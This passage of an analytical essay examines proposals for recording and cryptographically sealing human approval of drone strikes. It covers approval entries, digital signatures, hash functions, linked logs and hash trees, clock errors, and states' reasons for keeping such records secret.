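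The Pentagon already requires some of this information for software development. Under its September 2026 guidance, teams using AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test a program, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An attack entry could refer to that record instead of repeating it. But a development record will not show how well the program worked in the field. When the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

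The record should allow the operator more responses than yes or no. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an air traffic controller can do with a recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, or ask someone else to verify it. The same options would suit a drone operator. If the operator moves the aim point away from a house, the entry should keep both positions. ImpleoTV's *Amend Local Set* describes how drone-video data can already do this, by storing later corrections alongside the original values.

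*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant for guarding a military camp that can recommend gathering more information before deciding, though the user can bypass it and decide immediately. A bypass may be justified when vehicles are rushing towards the gate, but investigators would want to know about it.

*ANASSA* (2026), a civilian design for AI that works with geographic data, includes an approval record that is close to a template for the whole entry. The record holds the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the version of the plan that the person authorised. The evidence viewed is the most valuable of these items for a targeting decision and also the least reliable, because software can log that an image was open for 40 seconds but not that anyone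 looked at it.

An international text might eventually provide a basis for such entries. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, asked for wording on traceability to be restored to the Geneva draft.

### Tying the decision to a person

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest storing the operator's and the commander's identity codes in physical keys. Each would have to keep control of their key at all times, and the weapon would not operate without the keys.

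Adding a digital signature would strengthen this scheme. The key then contains a secret number that never leaves it. When a commander approves an attack, the key uses this number to compute a code from the text of the approval, and anyone with the matching public number can check the code. If someone changes the coordinates after the commander has signed, the check fails. Many forces could introduce this fairly easily. American service members, for example, already carry identity cards with chips that can sign documents.

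The signature proves that someone used the key, but not who that person was or what they thought. A crew may leave a card in its reader for a whole shift so that whoever is at the desk can work, and a busy commander may lend a card to a deputy. A card without a display also signs whatever the console sends, so faulty or malicious software could show the commander one target and obtain a signature for another. A small screen on the signing device, showing the target and its position, would reduce this risk.

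Other evidence can narrow down who used the key. A PIN or fingerprint check makes it harder to lend the key casually, the duty roster shows who should have been there, and the camera shows the user's hands. None of these is conclusive, but someone would have to defeat several of them at once to make a false attribution.

The commander is often not with the operator. If the commander approves an attack by radio and the operator types in the commander's name, the entry is only the operator's claim that the commander approved. The record should therefore state whether the approval came as a signed message, was recorded as speech, or was entered by someone other than the commander.

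A two-person rule requires two people to act before the weapon can fire. The best-known example is the launch of American land-based nuclear missiles, where two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Gubrud and Altmann do not require this, since they let the operator and the commander be the same person. If two signatures were required, one stolen card would not be enough to authorise an attack, and investigators would have two witnesses. But the requirement would slow down small drone teams, and two people who trust each other may exchange PINs.

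A genuine signature does not validly authorise an attack if the signer had no authority to approve it. The record therefore needs a delegation entry, also an addition, which states who may approve which targets, where and until when. Civilian designs show what this involves. In *ARC* (2026), a scheme for civil robots, an authorisation covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so permission to work alone in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. Sharma and Shah add that every delegation should refer to the one above it, have an expiry time and be revocable, and that nobody may pass on wider powers than they hold.

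A colonel might authorise a captain to approve strikes on rocket launchers in one sector until 18:00, provided that the estimate of civilian deaths is zero. Software could check a proposed strike against these limits in a fraction of a second, but it could not tell whether the estimate was honest. Revocation is harder to handle because a station that has lost contact may keep using powers that headquarters has withdrawn. Investigators would need to know both when the colonel signed the withdrawal and when it reached the station.

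### Recording an approval or requiring one

A system that enforces approval will fire only after checking that a valid approval exists, whereas one that only records approval will fire even if nobody has approved the attack. Gubrud and Altmann's physical keys partly enforce approval, but a key inserted at the start of a shift could unlock any number of attacks.

Designers have placed the barrier at different points. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) would limit AI models to structured outputs, not executable commands, and authorised people would turn those outputs into decisions. The Brazilian proposal requires a person to approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes furthest. Officers approve a mission plan by cryptographic signature, and the machine's chip enforces it. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue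 drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, so it is weak evidence that the idea would work in combat.

The barrier could also be built into the munition. The U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* describes work on a safe-and-arm device, which keeps a drone munition's warhead from exploding too early. A manufacturer could in principle design the device to require a valid approval before arming, although the Army does not propose this.

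A missing entry is more informative in a system that enforces approval than in one that only records it. If the system only records, the weapon may have attacked on its own, or a disk may just have been full. An enforcing system should make a shot without approval impossible, so a missing entry is a serious warning sign. However, a lost card or a jammed link could leave soldiers under fire with a weapon that does not work. They would rightly demand an emergency override. The system would then have to record each use of the override, and a unit that used it every day would in effect be back to recording alone.

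The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, which shows that a force will accept such a barrier when the danger of unauthorised use is great enough. It is much less likely to accept the cost and delay for a cheap drone that flies for 20 minutes. A state would still need records even if software enforced the approval, because it could replace that software as easily as any other.

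Either system must also show that the weapon carried out the approved action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in tests of software agents that a recorded approval does not by itself ensure that the agent carries out the approved action. For an attack, the approval should identify the target, its position, the weapon and the period of validity, and the weapon's record should contain the same items so that a reviewer can compare them. The record should also include refusals and withdrawn approvals, since an attack after a refusal is at least as serious as one that nobody discussed.

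The comparison should allow some difference, because vehicles move and measured positions are never exact. At Kunduz in 2015, a 200-metre limit might have triggered a warning to the gunship's crew, but they already distrusted the coordinates and might have overridden it.

### One attack as a series of entries

In the following invented attack, Sergeant Ruiz operates a drone searching for rocket launchers, and Captain Berg has the authority to approve a strike. The drone fires a missile and returns to base. "Proposals" marks the items from Gubrud and Altmann or from Altmann's later version.

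| Time | Entry | Stored at | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00:00 | Colonel Hansen signs a delegation: Berg may approve strikes on rocket launchers in sector 4 until 18:00 if the estimate of civilian deaths is zero | Headquarters | Addition |
| 14:00:00 | The recording window opens for the screen, the operator's hands and the drone's data | Station and drone | Proposals |
| 14:01:12 | Software version 3.2 labels vehicle A a launcher at 0.91 and vehicle B a launcher at 0.58 | Station | Addition |
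| 14:02:40 | Ruiz rejects B as a water tanker and moves the aim point on A away from a wall | Station | Addition |
| 14:03:30 | Ruiz sends Berg the position of A, a harm estimate of zero and a satellite image from three days earlier | Station | Addition |
| 14:06:20 | Berg signs an approval for A: one missile, within 200 metres of the stated position, valid until 14:12:00 | Headquarters and station | Identity from the proposals; signature and limits added |
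| 14:06:48 | Ruiz selects A | Station | Proposals |
| 14:06:55.0 | Ruiz gives the command to fire | Station | Proposals |
| 14:06:55.6 | The drone checks Berg's signature and stores a copy of the approval | Drone | Addition |
| 14:06:56.1 | A sensor on the drone detects the launch; the aim point is 38 metres from the approved position | Drone | Launch and time from the proposals; comparison added |
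| 14:06:57.0 | The use-of-force identifier arrives from the console | Drone | Proposals |
| 14:07:20 | Video shows the missile hitting A | Station | Proposals, if the window runs this long |
| 14:10:00 | The window closes; Ruiz reports seeing no civilians | Station | Window from the proposals; report added |

From the proposed parts alone, a reviewer could establish that someone at Ruiz's console ordered the shot under Berg's identity code while the drone was in contact, but not whether Berg had approved A or B. If the missile had hit the water tanker, every identity and time in the table could have been the same, and the reviewer could have found the mistake only from the position in the approval.

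### How much storage it takes

Video makes up nearly all of the data, because the text entries and signatures are small. If the state stores three video streams, one each for the screen, the hands and the drone's camera, at 5 megabits per second each, a ten-minute record would take up about 1.1 GB. Records of ten thousand such attacks would take up about 11 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive.

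The assumed rate may be low. MITRE, an American research organisation, described a test flight on which a drone's link carried synchronised video and data at 10.71 megabits per second. If all three streams ran at this rate, the record of one attack would take up 2.4 GB and records of 10,000 attacks 24 TB, which would still be cheap to store. At the assumed rate, records for the 1,000 targets that the administration wanted to hit on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken up 1.1 TB.

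The length of the recording window affects the total much more than the quality of the video. Eight hours of recording, about as long as drones followed the car in Kabul, would take 54 GB per attack, or 540 TB for 10,000 attacks. A large military could afford this, but it would need a staffed archive. Front-line units would need two and a half hours to send even the ten-minute record over a radio link of 1 megabit per second, so they would have to store it locally and hand it over later.

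### Lost links and destroyed weapons

Everything in the table depends on contact between the station and the drone, which an enemy will try to jam. If the link fails before anyone has approved an attack, a remotely operated weapon should not attack. The American directive of 2012 explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that had lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for lost links and relies on the general requirement to stop or ask for further instructions. The record should show when contact failed and what the drone did next.

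Some drones reportedly attack without contact with an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites a Ukrainian developer's account of ten drones that lost their link and then identified and engaged targets with onboard AI. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. For attacks like these, the only human decision to record would be the launch.

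If the link fails after the operator has selected a target, the directive still allows a semi-autonomous weapon to guide itself onto that target, so the loss of contact does not cancel the approval. The weapon should then store an image of the selected target and a track showing that its sensor stayed on that target. If commanders expect to have no communications at all, they have to give approval before launch. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, stresses this decision to authorise force before deploying the weapon. Such an approval has to state the limits of the mission, because nobody can add to it later.

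In the 2013 scheme, the console sends its identifier to the weapon just after the attack, so a few seconds of jamming could make an attack under full human control look like one without contact. A signed approval that the weapon stores before it fires would be more robust, because the weapon could only have received it through earlier contact.

A loitering munition destroys its own record when it hits the target. For such weapons, Altmann proposes sending the pre-attack data to the control station immediately and storing it there, along with the codes that protect both records. This saves the data but makes the record less independent, since the same people now hold both records. The stored data also omits anything that happened after the last transmission, when the munition may have turned towards something else.

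The enemy may recover a weapon that survives, along with the record stored on it. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones, although military models may encrypt their data or self-destruct to prevent this. A state that wants to keep the record on its weapon secret has to encrypt or erase it, but erasing it without a copy at the station would also destroy the state's evidence that a person had approved the attack.

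## How a record is sealed against later change

The force that carried out Sergeant Ruiz's attack keeps the files on its own computers. A technician with the right access could trim the video, change the recorded aim point or put another officer's name on the approval, and the edited file would look as genuine as the original. The hash that the state hands over under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would expose such changes.

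### What a hash function does

The method for computing a hash is public, so anyone who has the file can compute it again and compare the results. SHA-256, one of the most widely used methods, cuts the file into blocks of 512 bits. It starts from a fixed 256-bit number and mixes the first block into it through 64 steps of shifting, adding and combining bits. It then mixes the second block into the resulting 256-bit number, and so on until the file ends. The last number is the hash, which programmers usually write as 64 digits and letters.

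The hash has the same length whatever the size of the file. The 1.1 GB record of a ten-minute attack and a one-line approval each produce a 32-byte hash.

Any change to the file will almost certainly change its hash. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's definition of SHA-256, states that a change will produce a different hash "with a very high probability". This isn't guaranteed because there are far more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one.

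Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The hash is much too short to contain a video, and the only practical way to find a file that matches a given hash is to try one file after another.

Finally, with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions exist, but searching for one would take longer than any computer could keep running.

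### Why collisions matter when the state writes the record

An outsider who breaks into the archive and wants to replace a finished record without changing its hash has to find another record that matches that particular hash, which takes about 2^256 attempts by brute force. A state that writes its own record has an easier task, because it can prepare two versions before it hands over anything, and any two with the same hash will do. It can then submit the shared hash, wait to see what it is accused of, and produce the more convenient version.

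Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, estimate that finding two different documents with the same 256-bit hash would take about 2^128 attempts. Their scheme would let North Korea commit itself to a complete list of its nuclear sites and reveal the list piece by piece, so they also had to guard against a state that might cheat with its own documents. Finding any matching pair takes fewer attempts than finding a match for a given document, just as two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, although probably none of them shares yours. Even so, a machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would need about ten trillion years.

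With a weak hash function, the fraud takes little computing power. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published a hash in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* and announced that it belonged to a document naming the next president. They had prepared twelve documents, each naming a different winner, all with that hash. They had used MD5, an older function for which other researchers had found collisions in 2004. Making the twelve documents match took eleven collisions, each needing less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC. They hid the bits that made the hashes match in an image inside each file, and nobody who examined one file could tell that the others existed. A targeting video has even more room for bits that no viewer would notice.

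SHA-256 is much further from being broken. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) lists a collision for a version reduced to 31 of the 64 steps. In *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, Wain (2026) worked backwards from chosen hashes to real inputs, but only for versions of 19 and 20 steps. The 20-step attack took about 191 hours on a ten-core computer. Wain states that these attacks do not threaten the full function, and the gap between 20 and 64 steps supports this.

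A record may have to last for decades if it becomes evidence in a war crimes trial. SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256, failed in practice in 2017, when researchers made two different PDF files with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues note that experts had expected this for many years, which would have left time to switch. The warning can be much shorter. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that on 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a serious weakness that its AI model had found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. HAWK was a new candidate and not a hash function, so the case has little bearing on SHA-256. It is more relevant to the signatures on approvals, which must also stay trustworthy for as long as the record does.

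An easy precaution is to use two hash functions. Philippe and colleagues point out that they can be combined so that the result is secure if either of them is. Each side could then propose a function it trusts, which may matter to governments suspicious of a standard designed by an American intelligence agency. If doubts about a function arise later, the state can add a new hash to its old records while the old hash is still sound.

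### Why short records need a random value

Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is true for a hash of a whole attack record, because nobody can guess the exact noise in a video, but not for a hash of a short text in a fixed form, whose wording a thief could guess.

If the state sealed Captain Berg's approval separately and an enemy obtained the hash, the enemy could find out what Berg approved by hashing every possible approval until one matched. An enemy who already knew the form and the names of the likely officers might have to guess only which of ten types of target was approved, the minute of the day, and the position to the nearest ten metres within an area 100 kilometres square. That makes 10 × 1,440 × 100,000,000 combinations, or 1.44 trillion. At a billion hashes a second, which a single graphics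 card can exceed, the enemy could try them all in 24 minutes.

Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents an enemy from working out the text by guessing. If the number is 32 random bytes, the enemy could not feasibly guess both it and the text. The state stores the number with the record and hands over both when it opens the record. Neither the 2013 nor the 2024 version of the scheme includes this step, but Philippe and colleagues include it in theirs. Anyone who builds glass boxes should add it, particularly for the weapon's own data, which may be no more than a few readings and a status code.

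### From the console to the glass boxes

A glass box stores hashes and times. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because the hardware and software would be openly known, unlike those of a black box. In Ruiz's attack, their scheme would run as follows:

1. The recorder at the console saves the video, commands and identity codes in the state's own store.
2. The glass box at the console stores a hash of this record, together with the time of the command to attack, 14:06:55.0. The hash and the time form the use-of-force identifier.
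3. The console's glass box sends the identifier over the radio link to a second glass box on the drone, where it arrives at 14:06:57.0.
4. The drone's glass box, which has already registered the launch at 14:06:56.1, also stores a hash of the data that the drone's own systems generated. The data stay on the drone until the state downloads them.
5. Inspectors from the treaty implementing organisation visit periodically, copy the contents of both glass boxes, and check that the boxes work and are properly installed.

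If the organisation later asks about the attack, the state produces the original record, and the organisation computes the hash again. A match means the record is the one the state sealed.

The glass box on the weapon was an optional reinforcement in 2013. In Altmann's 2024 version it is a regular part, and the identifier includes the hashes and times from both ends. This version also adds a national server to which control stations could pass the codes. The organisation would download them from there through a secure channel, without waiting for the next inspection.

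Altmann's longer recording window also affects the sealing. The hash of the 2013 record can be ready at the moment of the command, because a computer can calculate it as the video comes in. In the 2024 version, recording continues after the command, but the console still sends the identifier immediately after the engagement. These requirements conflict if one hash must cover the whole record. In Ruiz's case, the recording window closes at 14:10:00, three minutes after the identifier reaches the drone. The simplest solution is to seal the record in two parts, one up to the command and one for what follows.

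It also matters which device computes the hash. The 2013 paper says only that the glass box records it, but Altmann's diagram shows the glass box computing it too. If the console computes the hash, its software could pass on the hash of a different file, and nothing in the glass box would reveal the substitution. If the glass box computes it, the whole data stream has to pass through a device whose design is public. Armed forces would want to be certain that the device keeps only the hash, and they could examine the design themselves.

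*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014, written with Altmann) suggests that the codes might also tie a record to a place. The post gives another reason to deposit codes instead of encrypted records, because someone might one day decrypt the records. A hash has no key that an enemy could steal.

### Comparing two clocks

Gubrud and Altmann require the command's time stamp to be earlier than the shot's. This is meant to catch a weapon that fires by itself before the console supplies a matching "command". But the two times come from different clocks, and neither version of the scheme covers how far off those clocks may be.

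Let c be the recorded time of the command and s the recorded time of the shot. If the console's clock may be wrong by up to e₁ in either direction and the drone's by up to e₂, the true interval between command and shot lies between

(s − c) − (e₁ + e₂) and (s − c) + (e₁ + e₂).

The command is certain to have come first only if the recorded gap is larger than the two errors added together.

In Ruiz's attack, the recorded gap between the command and the launch is 1.1 seconds. If each clock is accurate to a tenth of a second, the true gap is between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, so the command certainly came first. But suppose technicians set both clocks at 06:00 and each drifts by up to 20 parts in a million, which is ordinary for a cheap quartz clock. By 14:07 each could be wrong by nearly 0.6 seconds. The combined error could reach about 1.17 seconds, so the missile might have left just before Ruiz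 gave the command. The recorded times are the same in both cases, and an investigator could tell them apart only if the record also stated how accurate the clocks were.

Satellite navigation signals would keep both clocks accurate to far less than a thousandth of a second, but armies routinely jam and imitate these signals. It is safer to avoid comparing the clocks by having the drone's glass box also register when the command to fire arrives. The command and the launch then carry times from the same clock, and a constant error in that clock affects both equally. The state would still have to show that the command the drone received came from the console.

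A state's clocks could be wrong by accident or on purpose. Philippe and colleagues describe a scheme that limits this problem without relying on the state's clock. Inspectors supply a fresh random number, and the state includes it in the data before hashing. Since nobody could have known the number earlier, the state must have computed the hash after the inspectors issued it. The state must also have computed the hash before the organisation received it. If the organisation broadcast a new number every hour and received the hash at 14:20, it would know that the state had sealed the record between 14:00 and 14:20, whatever time the glass box recorded. A control station could receive the broadcast without transmitting anything.

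### Two extensions: linked hashes and hash trees

The Gubrud and Altmann scheme stores the identifiers as a list. If a state opened a glass box and removed one identifier before the next inspection, the rest of the list would look normal. Two standard techniques from research on tamper-evident logs would make this harder, though neither appears in the 2013 or 2024 proposal.

**Linking the hashes.** Each hash can include the one before it:

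h(i) = H(h(i−1), record, time)

The hash function H computes each new hash, h(i), from the new record and the previous hash, h(i−1). Suppose a console logs attacks 1, 2 and 3, and someone then deletes the record of attack 2. The stored hash of attack 3 was computed with the hash of attack 2, so it no longer matches the log before it. The forger can repair the log only by recomputing every later hash. If an outside body already holds any one of those later hashes, the recomputed version will differ from it and expose the change. A single 32-byte hash held outside is therefore enough to reveal a change to any record up to that point.

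Linking does not protect the end of the log. If the treaty organisation last collected a hash after attack 3, the state can still drop attacks 4 and 5 and continue from 3. A state could also keep two logs that match up to a certain attack and then differ, and show one to the organisation and the other to its parliament. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log is completely untrustworthy. They conclude that those who check the log must exchange the hashes they have received, or that the keeper must publish each hash where everybody sees the same version.

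Checking an entry in a linked log means going through every entry between it and the latest hash. If the log's hashes were computed from the full records, the checker would need all the videos in between. A practical version would use a hash of each record instead.

A hash tree lets someone check one record without going through the others. Suppose a state has 1,024 records. It computes a hash of each, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. Repeating this gives 256, then 128, and after ten rounds in all, a single hash called the root. The state hands over only the root.

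The state can later prove that a record was among the 1,024 by supplying the record and ten hashes, one for each round. The checker hashes the record, joins the result with the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, joins that result with the second, and so on through the tenth. If the final result matches the root that the state handed over, the record was in the set and has not changed. With 32-byte hashes, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

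For a thousand attacks this saves little data, since a linked log of that size would need only a few tens of kilobytes. It saves far more when a force logs every message and button press. Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, whereas a linked log would have needed about 800 megabytes. They also designed a tree that grows as entries arrive and lets the keeper prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than any control station would produce.

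A tree can also help show that search results are complete. In Crosby and Wallach's design, an entry can carry a mark, and every branch above it carries the mark too. If each use of the emergency override were marked, an investigator could ask for all of them and confirm that the state had left none out, because an unmarked branch cannot contain a marked entry. The investigator would still depend on the console to mark each use correctly.

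A hash tree may be most useful inside a single record. Gubrud and Altmann want the state to be able to reveal selected details of an attack, but a single hash of the whole record does not allow this, because checking it requires the entire file. If the state builds a small hash tree from the videos of the screen and the operator's hands, the approval and the weapon's data, it can release the approval alone and prove that it belongs to the sealed record. Splitting the record also limits the effect of accidental damage. One faulty bit on an old disk would make the hash check fail for an entire 1.1 GB file, but if each second of video had its own hash, the check would fail only for that second.

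If a clerk converts a video to a newer format or corrects a misspelt name, the file no longer matches its recorded hash, and an investigator cannot tell the change from forgery. The state therefore has to keep the original file unchanged and add any correction as a new entry with its own hash.

### False records and late seals

A seal shows only that a record has not changed since the state sealed it. If analysts had sealed the target folder for the school in Minab, with its outdated images, the hash would still match today even though the folder was wrong. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious source can insert garbage, and that their design only ensures that nobody can hide or alter it afterwards.

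The seal does not show that the record is complete. Linked hashes reveal when someone has removed an entry, but an attack that the console never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. The state can also destroy a record after sealing it. The hash then proves that the record once existed, but nobody can rebuild the video from it.

The hash would also be the same whether Ruiz pressed the button or a program imitated the press. Evidence that a person pressed it has to come from the record's contents, such as the signature and the video of the hands, and the seal protects those contents only against later changes.

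The delay before sealing therefore matters, because nobody can later see what happened to the data between the camera and the hash. If the console seals the record within a second, a forger needs software installed before the attack to alter the data as they pass through. It could replace an operator's identity code or insert a command that nobody gave. If the delay is an hour, a person can watch the video, notice the child in the courtyard and cut the end of the recording. If it is several days, the force can learn what journalists have found and stage a new recording to fit. Even the MD5 fraud depended on time, since each collision took many hours to compute.

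Between inspections, the glass box stands in the state's own barracks, where technicians have unlimited access to it. Crosby and Wallach observe that any system that relies on trusted hardware is only as secure as that hardware is against someone with complete physical access. If inspectors distrust the box, they can be sure of a record only from the day they copied its hash, not from the time the box stored it. If they visit every six months, the state could have half a year to replace both the record and the hash. Altmann's remote download could shorten this to minutes. It is probably the most important improvement in the 2024 version, although he presents it only as a way to allow more frequent access.

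Poor communications rarely justify sealing a record late. A front-line unit can send the hash in less than a thousandth of a second over a 1-megabit-per-second link, even though that link is too slow for the video. A commander may still hesitate to send it, because an enemy who detects the transmission learns that the unit is there and has probably just attacked.

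## Why states keep the records to themselves

Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the state that carried out Sergeant Ruiz's attack decides who sees the record of it and when. Most of the military reasons for restricting access are sound, but states also have reasons that have little to do with the enemy. Officials classify the file the same way in either case, so an outsider can seldom tell why a particular record is secret.

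### What an enemy could learn from each item

Video from the drone shows how well its camera works. An enemy who watched Ruiz's recording would learn how far away an operator can recognise a launcher, in what light, and whether a camouflage net makes any difference. The figures along the edge of the picture, such as height and zoom, would make the estimate more exact.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2025) weighed this risk when it reconsidered its footage of Hawija, Iraq. A Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State weapons facility in the town in June 2015, and at least 70 civilians died. The minister agreed to show one close-up video at a briefing once staff had removed the operational data. He withheld a second, wider video because it would reveal too much about how F-16s operate, and partner countries still flew them.

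A target folder can expose intelligence sources. If it mentions an intercepted call, the enemy will change phones. If it places a launcher in a barn that only four people knew about, the enemy can narrow the source to those four without being given a name.

Rules of engagement and delegations contain thresholds that an enemy can exploit. Colonel Hansen lets Captain Berg approve a strike only if the estimate of civilian deaths is zero, so an enemy who knew this would park launchers beside occupied houses. American officials made a similar argument after the journalist Nick Turse requested the military's review of a drone strike near El Buur in Somalia, which killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter on 1 April 2018. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Turse v. U.S. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon could withhold parts of the file, including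 material from a six-page exhibit. The exhibit covered approval levels for different activities, rules of engagement and command arrangements, which are much of what an authorisation record would hold. The officials said enemies could use such details to get around American procedures and target American forces.

Time stamps show how quickly a force reacts. In Ruiz's attack, the missile left the drone 5 minutes and 44 seconds after the software labelled the launcher, and Berg's approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds of that. A launcher crew could learn little from the time stamps of one attack, but from those of fifty it could work out how long it can safely stay in one place. A state may be especially reluctant to show a rival this delay because, according to Altmann, faster reaction is probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons.

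Entries about failures are also useful to an enemy. A list of lost links would show its jamming units which of their attempts had worked. The entry in which the software marked a water tanker as a possible launcher, with a score of 0.58, would help an enemy build decoys, especially if it had a hundred similar entries.

An enemy who learned the names of operators could threaten them or their families. Using identity codes in the records would help, as long as the list that matches codes to names is kept separately. Turse contested other deletions from the El Buur file but did not argue against those made for personal privacy.

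Governments sometimes add that an enemy could use the images as propaganda. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let the government withhold images of a Guantánamo detainee because it thought extremists could use them to incite violence. If courts applied the same reasoning to air strikes, the government's case for secrecy would be strongest for the footage that looked worst.

### Legal risk, embarrassment and other people's secrets

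A record that clears a state of using an autonomous weapon also identifies the person who ordered the attack, and that person becomes a suspect if the attack was unlawful. After the Dutch defence ministry found lost footage of Hawija in 2025, the minister opened an inquiry into the detachment commander's failure to report possible civilian casualties, according to NL Times' *Defense Minister launches new investigation into 2015 Hawija bombing*. Other officers may well conclude that they are safer without recordings.

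The executive order on classification that applied in Turse's case forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or spare an organisation embarrassment. Turse argued that officials had broken this rule, citing reports that the woman and child were easy to distinguish from a man, that a second missile killed them as they ran from a pickup truck, and that the military took a year to acknowledge their deaths.

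The judge wanted evidence that the classification was improper or that officials had acted in bad faith, which is hard to find without seeing the file. He declined to read the withheld parts. He reasoned that the Pentagon had released enough for Turse to question the strike's legality, which if anything suggested good faith. This is a fair point about the released pages, but it hardly shows what the others contained. The officials had sworn that they were not withholding material to avoid embarrassment, but such statements are routine. Malloy (2018), a Pentagon official with authority to classify information, gave the same assurance in another case.

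Some of the secret information belongs to allies. The main report on El Buur was marked as closed to all foreigners, while the exhibit could be shared with cleared personnel in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the Dutch approved the Hawija strike after American investigators advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. A full Dutch record of the decision would therefore contain American intelligence, which the Netherlands could not normally publish without American consent.

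Companies also have proprietary information to protect. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation at the Geneva talks said the final report must not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An authorisation record doesn't need to include any of these, because a version number and a hash are enough to identify the program. But the program's stored recommendations would show how often it was wrong, which its manufacturer might want to keep from competitors and customers.

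### Which reasons fade with time

Revealing details of an attack is most dangerous before it happens. Castanet's *Lawmakers hear from Navy admiral who ordered attack* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had endangered service members by sharing information about a strike in Yemen over the messaging app Signal. Once a missile has landed, the enemy knows when and where it struck. The drone's position and the limits of Berg's sector may remain sensitive for some weeks. Altmann's delay of some months, probably not much more than a year, is long enough for such information.

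Many of the reasons for keeping these records secret last for years. A Dutch minister was still keeping the F-16's methods secret ten years after the Hawija strike, and a camera's limits stay sensitive until its last user retires it. Approval thresholds stay sensitive until commanders change them. Informants and operators may be in danger for life. The fear of prosecution can also last a lifetime, because many countries set no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. Embarrassment usually fades sooner, as ministers and generals leave office, though the institution may go on defending its earlier account.

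A state that had to release the whole record at once would have a legitimate reason to refuse for decades. If it sealed the parts separately, it could release the approval, the delegation and the times after a year while keeping the target folder and most of the video sealed.

### What a stolen list of hashes would reveal

Altmann repeated in 2024 that a stolen database of hashes would provide no useful intelligence. With random values added to short texts, this holds for the contents of the records. But every use-of-force identifier also includes a time, and inspectors who copy the hashes from a glass box know which console it belongs to. Suppose a thief counts the identifiers from three consoles over six nights:

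| Night | Console A | Console B | Console C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 May | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 May | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 May | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 May | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 May | 0 | 2 | 14 |

Console A stopped firing after 3 May, and console C started two nights later at a higher rate. The crew may have moved, or a fresh unit may have arrived with more missiles. The enemy also knows when and where missiles hit its own troops, so it can match those times to the list and work out which sector each console covers. If C's attacks all fell in the south, the enemy would have good reason to expect more there. If no console fired between 01:40 and 02:20, the crews probably change over then.

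The exact times reveal more. Ruiz's missile left the drone at 14:06:56 and hit the launcher at 14:07:20. An enemy who had noted the time of the explosion and knew that such missiles average 300 metres a second could use the launch time to work out that the drone had been about seven kilometres away.

A US court took this sort of inference seriously in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2015). The ACLU had asked for what it called "strike metadata" on drone attacks, including dates, locations, and the number and identities of people killed. The court found that such details could reveal the drone programme's scope, successes and limitations. The request covered much more than times, so the ruling does not show that a judge would keep a bare list of hashes and times secret. But the executive order in Turse's case also lets officials classify individually harmless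 facts if together they reveal something more, and such a list could meet that test.

A stolen list would do less damage the older it was. If inspectors collected the hashes every six months, most of what a thief could infer from them would be out of date. Altmann's remote download would leave less time for forgery, but it would also let anyone who stole the database follow the war almost in real time. Gubrud and Altmann do not discuss this trade-off.

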